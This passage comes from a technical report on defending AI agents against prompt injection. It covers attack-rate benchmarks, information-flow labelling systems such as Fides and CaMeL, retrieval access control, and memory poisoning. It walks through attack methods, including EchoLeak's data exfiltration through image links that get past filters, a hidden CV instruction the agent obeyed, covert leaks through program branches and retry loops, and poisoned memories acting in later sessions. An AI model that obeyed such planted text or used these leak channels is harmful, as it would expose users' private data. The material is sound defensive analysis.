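Later tests differ in what they count. *CodeIPI*, a test for coding agents from the UK government's AI Security Institute, has 35 samples with an injection and 10 without, to check for false alarms. Testers plant fake secrets in the agent's container, which has no outside connection, so they can detect an attempted leak without real harm. The test separately counts how often an agent openly flags an injection, which is more useful to its user than silently ignoring it.

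*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition run by the security company Gray Swan in which attackers had to hijack an agent without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and every model failed at least some of the time.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's own results from August 2026. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write attacks, and only about one in 2,000 of its direct attacks worked on GPT-5.6 Sol. For indirect attacks, Sol's average failure rate was 3.77%. The gap fits the difference between the two problems. A model can often reject outright a user's attempt to override the system prompt, but it has to read a tool's output closely and use much of it.

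These rates don't measure the probability of a break-in during ordinary use, and they are hard to compare across companies because the developers' tests differ. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged*, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 with an outside benchmark, an attack tool and 129 browser environments of its own, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal evaluation of connectors. Comparing them would require running the same attacks against both companies' products.

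### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

In July 2026, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to attack two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and compare the results. Anthropic published the comparison in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios for indirect injection, did not show them to Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. Outside a test, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as leaked data, financial fraud or stolen login details.

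| Product and setting | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | Recent Claude models, on average | 0.09% |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% |
| Codex, full access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |
| Codex, automatic review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |

In auto mode and automatic review, an automated check replaces the user's approval of individual actions. For GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review reduced successful attacks by about 70%. For the Claude models, there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models at 720 attempts each, it represents two successes in 2,160 attempts. The low figures for Claude are therefore mainly evidence of the models' trained resistance, and this test can't show how well auto mode would stop attacks that got past that resistance.

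Anthropic paid for the study and sells one of the two products compared, so the set-up deserves scrutiny. Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, which is not among the models in the results, so no attack was tuned to a model being tested. This could favour either side, because the attacks might work better on Opus 4.7's successors than on a competitor's model, or worse if Anthropic had trained the successors against Opus 4.7's weaknesses. The reasoning settings also differed, with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum and the Claude models at "high".

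Both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, so the test left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. OpenAI's models did worse on browser tasks, where those protections might have made a difference. OpenAI also released a new version of its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results, and Anthropic acknowledges that the update could change them.

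An average also doesn't show how the successes are distributed across scenarios. The 5.83% rate is 42 successes in 720 attempts, which could come from just five scenarios that worked most of the time or from 42 that each worked once. An attacker would much prefer the first case, because they need only one dependable attack.

### How far a low rate can be trusted

Trained resistance is arguably now good enough for many uses. Much of the hostile text an agent meets was written without a particular agent in mind. Even the Trajectory Labs attacks, which were tuned on a related model, almost never worked on the newest Claude models with permission checks bypassed. If an agent that summarises public web pages and can't send anything did follow a hostile instruction, which would be rare, it would do little damage. Anthropic relied partly on the Trajectory Labs results when it made auto mode the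 default for many customers, but it still tells them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

The sceptical case starts from the fact that an attacker gets to choose, and can try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 5.83%, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 12 attempts, and at 0.09% after about 770. These numbers only give a sense of scale, because real attempts aren't independent. Some attacks work repeatedly and others never do. Still, an attacker who can plant text on web pages automatically could make 770 attempts without much difficulty.

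A bigger problem is that p is measured against one set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Those defences were older and often protected weaker models, so the 90% figure should not be applied to 2026 models. The result still shows that a near-zero rate can mean little when the attacks were not designed for the defence being tested.

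The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports a more recent counterexample, a working attack on Claude Code in auto mode and on Codex with automatic review, both in their standard configurations. When a user asked the agent to check an outside software library for security problems, text planted in the library could make the agent run the attacker's code. Most of the models involved were older than those in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but Claude Sonnet 5 was in both. A model can therefore resist all 720 attempts in an evaluation and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for a particular use.

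The sceptics have mostly been right so far. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day in the first half of August 2025 on flaws in agent products, including ChatGPT, Codex, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. Models have improved a lot since then, so those reports are not a reliable description of current ones. But Gray Swan's competition and the AI Now attack, both from 2026, suggest that determined attackers can still succeed.

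The two positions concern different attackers and different stakes, so they conflict less than they seem to. Trained resistance stops most opportunistic attacks, which may be enough for an agent with little access. But someone has a reason to spend weeks attacking an agent that holds a payment account or confidential records, and no published rate measures how well the agent would resist that effort. Its safety then depends on whether anything outside the model would stop the action the attacker wants. If the mail tool accepts only Alice's address, the model cannot send the report to Bob, even if an attacker persuades it to try.

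## Labels that track untrusted and confidential data

A mail tool that accepts only Alice's address can still send her a report containing a paragraph from a personnel file she is not allowed to read, and the address may not be hers if the assistant copied it from an outsider's web page. To catch these cases, software has to track where data came from and who may see it. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data, carrying them through each computation, and checking them before an action takes effect.

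The method is about fifty years old and has two halves. In *SPA* (2026), Girrens and Wang trace the secrecy half to Bell and LaPadula, whose model keeps sensitive data from people not authorised to receive it. The other half comes from Biba, whose model keeps unreliable data from influencing actions that need reliable inputs.

### Labels and joins

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies both integrity and confidentiality labels to agents in a system called Fides, which Prudentia later built on. An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A confidentiality label can be either public or secret, but a set of permitted readers is more useful.

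The labels form a lattice. This means that they have an order, written ⊑, and that any two of them have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Data may flow from a lower label to a higher one but not back. For integrity, T ⊑ U, so anything that mixes trusted and untrusted data is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

For confidentiality, a label with fewer readers ranks higher, and the join is the intersection of the two sets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, then only B and C may read a text that draws on both:

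{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The combined label excludes A, who may not read the second document, and D, who may not read the first. Integrity labels can also be sets that list everyone who might have written the data, and their join is the union. The combined text would then carry the integrity label {A, B, C, D}, since any of the four could have contributed to it.

In the report task, the labels might develop like this:

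| Data | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Approved records | Trusted | User, manager, Alice |
| Outside web page | Untrusted | Everyone |
| Salary file | Trusted | User, manager |
| Report from the records and the web page | Untrusted | User, manager, Alice |
| The same report with one salary figure added | Untrusted | User, manager |

Alice loses access as soon as the salary figure is added. The software derives the label from the sources, so it doesn't have to recognise the figure as sensitive.

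### Rules for checking a call

Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The *integrity rule* allows a consequential action only if the choice of tool and all the arguments are trusted:

ℓ_tool ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

Here ℓ_tool is the integrity label on the decision to call the tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on its arguments. The *confidentiality rule* allows a call that sends data out only if everyone it reaches may read that data:

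R ⊆ S

R is the set of recipients and S is the set of permitted readers.

The confidentiality rule does not prevent prompt injection. A planted line could still make the assistant send Alice a useless report, but it could not make it send the salary figure to anyone who is not a permitted reader. Under the integrity rule alone, the assistant may send data to people who are not permitted readers, but only when nothing untrusted has influenced the decision, so the user presumably wanted it.

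Declassification is the permitted release of restricted data, and it is *robust* if an attacker cannot influence it. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real–Ideal Paradigm* (2026) formally defines robustness to mean that for every attacker who tampers with the system's data, there is an equivalent attacker who only watches, so tampering gains the attacker nothing.

A looser policy accepts a call that satisfies either rule. Declassification remains robust, because any accepted call that breaks the confidentiality rule must satisfy the integrity rule. But the policy lets outsiders steer calls that leak nothing, such as posting spam that contains only data the channel's members may already read. Payments and deletions must therefore satisfy the integrity rule, since their main danger is not a leak.

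### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

People can apply the same reasoning to a whole agent without any special software. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into sending out the private data. With GitHub's MCP server, for example, an agent could read public issues filed by anyone, access private repositories, and leak private data through pull requests.

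Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this beyond data theft. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human supervision or another reliable check. In Meta's example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to forward the user's inbox. The developer could remove A by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, B by running it without any sensitive data, or C by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

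In terms of labels, the Rule of Two lets a session act if it contains either no untrusted input or nothing sensitive. This applies the "either rule" policy to a whole session and has a similar weakness. Willison welcomed the rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) but objected that untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm together even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B (access to sensitive systems or private data) covers every system that matters, so an agent without B might act only inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label on the two-property combinations in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading answers the objection, but developers must still decide which systems matter.

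Both rules are coarse. The report assistant needs all three properties as soon as it opens an outside document, even if nothing from that document reaches the message to Alice. Meta allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, an agent could browse the internet first, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. That wouldn't help the report assistant, because it has to send the message at the end.

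### How Fides keeps the context trusted

Software can track labels more precisely than a session-wide rule does, but much of that precision is lost when data passes through the model. Any part of a prompt may affect any part of the output, so the only safe assumption is that everything the model writes carries the join of the labels on everything it has read. Once an agent reads one untrusted email, its tool calls must therefore be treated as untrusted for the rest of the session.

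Fides mostly avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the latest three emails and, if one requests a meeting, add it to the calendar. In Costa and colleagues' design, the agent would proceed as follows:

1. The user's request enters the context as trusted and public. The planning model asks to read three emails.
2. The mail tool returns the emails with labels on their fields. Fides compares each label with the context's label. If adding a field would raise the context's label, Fides stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only a name such as #read_emails_0.
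3. The planning model asks a *quarantined* model, which has no tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. Constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens that a model can generate, forces the answer to be true or false. The answer goes into a new variable that keeps the emails' untrusted label.
4. The planning model inspects the answer, which is now the only untrusted information in its context.
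5. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a fixed format. The planning model requests a calendar entry using the name of the variable that holds them.
6. The harness replaces the name with the stored details. Before the call runs, a policy engine checks the labels on the decision and on each argument.

Under the strict integrity rule, the final check would fail because an untrusted answer influenced the decision to create the entry. Fides therefore adds the data's type to its label. It ranks types by how much information they can carry, from a Boolean (true or false) to a choice from a fixed menu to free text. A policy can accept an untrusted Boolean because one bit is too small to hold an instruction. It can also set different rules for different arguments, such as requiring a message's recipient to be trusted while accepting an untrusted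 body.

Some tasks don't require the planning model to see the data it handles. To forward three emails to a colleague, it can pass the variable #read_emails_0 straight to the messaging tool. If the user wants a summary, the quarantined model writes it into another variable.

An attacker can still fool the quarantined model. A hostile email might get it to return an empty summary or report a meeting that nobody requested. Fides limits the damage to the value of that variable. That may be enough protection for a calendar, but not for every decision. An attacker would need to falsify only one bit to change the yes-or-no release approval that Zhou and Zhang imagine.

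### The AgentDojo results from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. The table shows the percentage of user tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic agent with label tracking and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
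| Fides with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With checks on, Fides completed on average 8% more tasks than the basic agent (about 50% against 42%). With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, the advantage was 16%. With GPT-4o, Fides had no advantage on travel tasks. The policies let many travel tools run on untrusted input, so the checks did not lower the basic agent's score, while GPT-4o's clumsy use of variables lowered Fides's score. With o1, Fides's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

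With suitable policies, Fides stopped every attack, while the basic agent without checks allowed 152 and Fides with its checks turned off allowed 21. Hiding text in variables therefore reduces the danger considerably, but the checks are still necessary. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against the full system, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real breach. Such discrepancies mostly arose because the scorer counted as successes calls that Fides had blocked, actions that the policy allowed, or altered text that did not change what the agent did.

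The labels in this test were better than a real deployment would have. AgentDojo does not include labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A company installing an agent does not know which fields attackers will use, and wrongly labeling a field "trusted" would let an attack through. The tests also left out constrained answers, which the researchers found unnecessary for most of the tasks, so the results do not show how safe it is to act on an untrusted Boolean. The completion figures are mainly of historical interest because both models are several generations old.

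### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

The quarantined model comes from the *dual-model pattern*, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but can only return values. This separation protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them.

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, adds protection for the data. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model sees the user's trusted request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter then runs the program and makes the tool calls. In one of their examples, the plan has three steps:

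1. Read the messages in a channel.
2. Have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them.
3. Send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.

A hostile message in the channel cannot add a fourth step, because the privileged model has already written the plan and never sees the messages. But anyone who can post in the channel can give a false address for Bob, and the plan would then deliver the message to an attacker. CaMeL therefore attaches to each value a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, a Python function written for that tool examines the arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call. A function that requires a trusted recipient would stop the message. (CaMeL calls the records "capabilities", but they describe data and do not confer a right to use anything, as Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets do.)

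CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, whereas Fides lets the planning model choose each step as results arrive. CaMeL's policies are also more flexible than comparing labels, but Girrens and Wang point out that safety then depends on someone writing each tool's policy correctly and completely. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) expect organisations with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies. They work for a security company and propose their own additions to CaMeL, but the problem is probably familiar to anyone who has maintained access rules at that scale.

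Strict checking of this kind reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completes. Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, writes a complete plan and checks all its data flows before any tool runs. With label checks on, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo, but the share of tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, mainly because many legitimate tasks need an action to depend on outside data. SPA also abandons a task when its plan fails a check, without letting the planning model try again.

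CaMeLoT addresses failed plans by checking a CaMeL plan before execution against rules that cover the whole plan, and returning any violation to the planning model for repair. This is safer than replanning during execution because no tool has yet run and no outside text has arrived. Even so, the owner of an agent that does low-stakes work might reasonably rely on a model's trained resistance rather than lose nearly half of the tasks the agent would otherwise complete.

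### What label tracking misses

The strongest standard for information flow is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. For secrecy, it means that if two runs of a system differ only in their secrets, someone who sees only the public outputs cannot tell the runs apart. Barthe (2026) explains in *Formalization of security* that the same definition covers integrity if untrusted inputs replace secrets and trusted results replace public outputs.

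Fides guarantees a weaker property called *explicit secrecy*. Take two starting states d₁ and d₂ that agree on all public data, written d₁ =_L d₂. Let g be the combined effect of the particular steps that the agent took in one run. Explicit secrecy requires that

g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)

For any fixed sequence of steps, then, changing the secrets does not change the public results. But the secrets may affect which sequence the agent follows. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only when a confidential budget exceeds a certain amount. Even if the email contains only a greeting and explicit secrecy holds, the supplier learns something about the budget from receiving it.

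Costa and colleagues accept this gap deliberately. They say noninterference would essentially require Fides to forbid any call with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. Web browsers and many other systems make the same compromise. This compromise stops an attacker from copying out a document in one step, but one who can observe many of the agent's choices may learn a lot.

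Even when a system tries to track such choices, programs can leak information through them. Garby and colleagues adapt a classic example to CaMeL. A program starts with two flags, tmp and rich, both true. If a secret account balance is above a threshold, the program sets tmp to false. If tmp is still true, it sets rich to false. It then sends an email if rich is true.

When the balance is high, the program skips the line that would change the variable `rich`. CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that runs, so `rich` keeps its public label even though its value reveals that the balance is high. The policy check therefore treats the condition as public and allows the email to be sent.

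They also found a leak outside the part of CaMeL that tracks labels. CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary loop that retries after failures. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome reveals one bit of it. Many security systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run, but the loop allows a program to repeat the leak until it has extracted the entire secret. Tallam and Miller list similar leaks through error messages, the time an operation takes, and the number of times a loop contacts a website.

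Garby and colleagues instead designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes it on. They gave computer-checked proofs of a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including agents that generate and run code. The theorem allows for the randomness of language models, but it does not cover what an observer learns from whether a program finishes.

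On AgentDojo's banking tasks, an agent built in LLMbda completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with CaMeL's policy checks turned off, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. This suggests that strict tracking need not halve an agent's usefulness, although banking is only one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks.

### When every label becomes "untrusted"

The most common objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until the system blocks nearly everything. As long as a model's output must carry the labels of all its inputs, every piece of data in a long session eventually gets every label, and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organizations, supports the method but calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem.

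Selective hiding slows the spread, because text that stays in a variable does not affect the context's label. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent run a contaminating call in a separate branch. The resulting restrictions stay in that branch unless something from it returns to the main session. Both techniques work only if the agent can continue without reading the text itself.

An agent often can't settle its sequence of tool calls in advance. When Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks, the right sequence depended on what a tool returned in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of banking and messaging tasks. Typed answers help when there are only a few possible next steps, such as scheduling a meeting, forwarding an email or sending an out-of-office reply. They don't help when the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, as several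 of the banking tasks do. Fides blocks most of these tasks by design, because an attacker who controlled the file would control the payment.

Designers must also decide how much data should share one label. If a whole email has a single label, the system trusts a reliable date and sender address no more than the body. Labeling each field separately avoids this, as long as the tool returns data in separate fields. Web pages and long documents have no such divisions, and the boundaries between tokens do not show where one source ends and another begins. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests using boundaries that software already records, such as the start of a message or the website that a passage came from.

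Digital signatures could support more precise labels, for instance by showing that documentation comes from a software library's maintainer. But a signature proves only who published the text, which might still be wrong or include an outsider's contribution.

### Declassification and endorsement

Some useful tasks break the basic rules, so a practical system needs controlled exceptions. One is declassification, as when the user agrees to show Alice one salary figure. The other is *endorsement*, which lets untrusted data influence a decision that would normally require trusted data, as when a Prudentia user approves all the requests in an email at once.

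A careless exception can undo the labels' protection. *Agent libOS* (2026) draws on older research that classifies releases by what data they cover, who may authorise them, and where and when they may happen. Agent libOS ties each release to a particular actor, recipient and content, and to the versions of the content's sources. The agent can use each release only once. If the assistant changed the report after the user agreed to show Alice the salary figure, it would need permission again. Agent libOS cannot control what Alice does with the report once she has it.

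LLMbda makes each endorsement a visible instruction in the program, so a reviewer can find it. Garby and colleagues also proved that endorsing data, which changes only its integrity label, leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. For example, an endorsed email could lead an agent to schedule the wrong meeting, but the endorsement itself would not make a secret file readable by outsiders. Garby and colleagues contrast LLMbda's endorsements with the typed answers in Fides, where a reviewer of a particular run cannot easily tell a harmless exception from a leak that fits in a Boolean.

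Asking the user about every exception would soon become tiresome, so Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) use a separate model for some of these decisions in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*. Their system, FLOWSEAL, protects records that an assistant holds about one person from others who try to extract them. Once the assistant has read a protected record, software intercepts every attempt to write or send something to an unknown recipient. A checking model then receives only the protected records and the proposed output, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

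One attack in their study shows why the checker needs the records as well as the output. The attacker creates a shared page that mixes true and false details about someone's health, then asks the assistant to delete the entries that don't match its records. The assistant writes nothing sensitive, but the entries left on the page reveal which details are true.

Across the attacks tested, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Its confidentiality proof assumes that the checking model never wrongly returns "SAFE". The study also excludes prompt injection, so it does not show what would happen if an attacker got the assistant to output text designed to mislead the checker.

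### Measuring influence

Another response to the spread of labels is to estimate how much each input influenced an output, instead of assuming that every input did. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) does this with a graded label measured in bits. The method slightly changes the numbers that represent a chosen span of the prompt inside the model, then measures how much the next-token probabilities change. If the probabilities barely change, little information flowed from that span to the output.

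The underlying quantity is mutual information, which says how much one random variable reveals about another. It is too expensive to calculate exactly for a large model, so GIF approximates the model near the current prompt by a simple noisy channel, Y = AU + N. U is the random change to the span, N is noise, and the matrix A describes how strongly the output responds to changes in each direction. The mutual information then has a closed form:

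I(U; Y) = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

The I on the right is the identity matrix, and τ sets the size of the changes. If A is zero, the span has no effect and the result is zero bits.

In the main example, an agent screens job candidates against an employer's criteria. A candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000, and the agent obeys. GIF attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to the remaining text. A simple untrusted label would have marked the recommendation as tainted whether or not the agent had obeyed.

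GIF missed almost no harmful flows on three sets of agent tests. When Štorek and colleagues used it to select passages for a small open model to judge, the two together matched or exceeded GPT-5.5's combined score for precision and recall at less than an eightieth of the cost. GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. However, measurements from a small model also predicted the strong influences in models up to 200 times larger.

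Their proof guarantees that GIF does not underestimate the flow from very small changes to one particular prompt. An attacker can rewrite the whole text, so the proof gives no general limit on what hostile text can do. If a system ignored influence below some threshold, an attacker could look for wording that stayed under it. An honest CV should also strongly influence a hiring recommendation, so a high score is not evidence of an attack. The employer still has to specify which parts of the recommendation a candidate's text may affect, for example the summary of their experience but not the salary.

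## Retrieval and memory across tasks

Fides and CaMeL track labels within a single task. Many agents also use text from outside the task, such as a company's stored documents or notes from earlier conversations. That text often reaches the model with no record of who wrote it or who may read it.

### How retrieval works

A model can answer questions about documents it never saw in training if software finds the relevant passages and puts them in the prompt. The usual name for this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software first splits the documents into passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a user asks something, the software embeds the question too and compares it with the passages, typically by cosine similarity:

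cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is a passage's. A result closer to 1 means a better match. The software pastes the best few matches into the prompt.

The score reflects only subject matter. In the report task, the assistant might search the company's files for quarterly results and retrieve a consultant's memo with a line asking for a copy to go to Bob, and a board paper with figures the user is not allowed to see. Checking the user's access rights would keep out the board paper but not the memo. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that an attacker can plant instructions in a document with a low classification, which the user is allowed to read.

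### Access rights in retrieval

Many systems fetch the nearest passages first and then discard those the user isn't allowed to read. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, cites a finding by Namboothiri that this order still exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of baseline queries. Filtering after retrieval can also leave too little text to answer from, if most of the nearest passages come from files the user can't open.

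A safer design searches only this set of documents:

{d : P ⊆ S(d)}

P is the set of people who will see the answer, and S(d) is the set of people permitted to read document d. The check applies the confidentiality rule before any text enters the context. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that the check has to cover everyone in the interaction. Otherwise, an assistant in a group chat could quote a file that the person asking is allowed to read but a colleague in the chat is not.

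Some systems instead ask a language model which documents a person's role entitles them to see. *ARBITER* (2025) did this with 85% accuracy on synthetic roles, so about one decision in seven was wrong. This method might be useful as an extra filter, but it can't replace an access list.

Access lists and labels can also fail, because they depend on people to keep them accurate and on software to enforce them. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed a bug, first identified in January 2026, that let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential even when data loss prevention policies were in place.

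### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's mail, files and Teams chats. They called it EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack that runs as follows:

1. An attacker emails an employee. The text reads like instructions to the recipient and never mentions AI, so Microsoft's prompt-injection filter lets it through.
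2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material. The researchers made this more likely by writing a long email with sections on many common workplace topics.
3. Following the email, the model puts the most sensitive information in its context into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removes outside links from its answers, but the filter misses a less common way of writing them.
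4. The employee's browser loads the image automatically. The request goes through a Microsoft service that the page trusts, which passes it to the attacker's server with the data in the address.

The attack worked because an outsider's text was in the same context as internal data, and because displaying an image also sent data. The employee didn't have to click anything. Access rights would not have stopped it, because Copilot retrieved only what the employee could already read. A confidentiality check would have, but only if the designers had recognised that loading an image can send data.

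An attacker could have obtained anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any emails or files it had retrieved. But EchoLeak remained a demonstration, and Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. INCIBE's official record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. These options do more than the stripping to separate outsiders' text from internal data, but they also cause Copilot to leave relevant mail out of its answers.

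Copilot has since had a similar problem. In June 2026, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, a chain of three bugs in Copilot's enterprise search. One click on a link to a genuine microsoft.com address could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and indexed files.

### How agents write and reread memory

A document collection mostly contains what people have put there, whereas an agent's long-term memory contains what software has saved from the agent's own sessions. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe a session's use of memory with two functions:

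cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the retrieval function ρ uses the user's request xₜ to select notes cₜ from the memory Mₜ₋₁. After the session, the update function U adds material to the memory from the session's record τₜ, which includes tool results as well as the user's words. Some systems keep the record nearly whole, while others use a model to extract facts, link related notes or merge new material into old.

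In *memory poisoning*, an attacker gets false or hostile text saved so that it influences later tasks. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email containing the false claim that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice. If the memory system saves the claim as a preference, the agent may forward every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

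The claim can also gain authority when it is stored and retrieved as memory. It arrives as a tool result, which a well-trained model should treat only as information. In the MemoryDojo tests, the harness prepends retrieved memories to the user's next request. Hermes, an agent studied in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), goes further and copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so an attacker's sentence can appear among the instructions that the model has learned to trust most. Hermes was substantially easier to poison than OpenClaw, the other agent in the study, partly because it also saves new memories more freely.

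### Measurements of memory poisoning

MINJA, an early attack, used only ordinary queries to plant harmful records in an agent's memory. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's developers reported that they planted the records more than 95% of the time and that the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on most datasets. Those tests largely used idealised conditions. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) later showed that outside content could make commercial assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, save invented memories about their users. Warnings in the prompt did not consistently prevent this.

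Yang and colleagues compared five open-source memory systems in November 2026. They combined AgentDojo tasks into 155 sequences of up to 60 sessions. Each session started with a fresh context, but the memory carried over throughout the sequence. In most runs, they added hostile text to one tool result in the first session and did not intervene again. They also had a second model refine the text for each memory system, using feedback from practice runs in a separate environment.

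The table shows the results of the refined attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, from 93 sequences that each stay within one area of work, such as banking. All figures are percentages.

| Memory system | Form of memory | Obeyed at once | Saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 19.4 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 44.0 | 71.0 |
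| Graphiti | Graph of relations | 4.3 | 100.0 | 30.6 | 9.3 | 30.1 |
| Letta | Hierarchy | 25.8 | 95.7 | 72.2 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 9.7 | 77.4 | 71.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 24.7 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 29.8 | 66.7 |

The most worrying result is that an agent can ignore planted text at first and still act on it in a later session. With Graphiti, the agent obeyed the text immediately in only 4 of the 93 sequences, but it did what the attacker wanted in some later session in 28. The memory system saves the tool result whether or not the agent followed the planted text, so ignoring the text at first does not keep it out of memory. An ordinary injection test that ends after one task would count most of these 28 cases as successful defences.

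The attack's success also depends heavily on how a system stores and retrieves notes. Graphiti saved the hostile text every time but retrieved it least often. In one banking run with the unrefined text, it stored the instruction word for word, but its search returned short facts that omitted it. Even without refinement, the attack affected between 14.5% and 45.7% of sequences, depending on the memory system.

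The attack is weaker when the memory already holds ordinary material. When Yang and colleagues first loaded about 50 harmless conversations, the share of later tasks affected fell to between 0% with Letta and 5.3% with Memora. However, the attack still worked at least once in 45% of runs with Memora.

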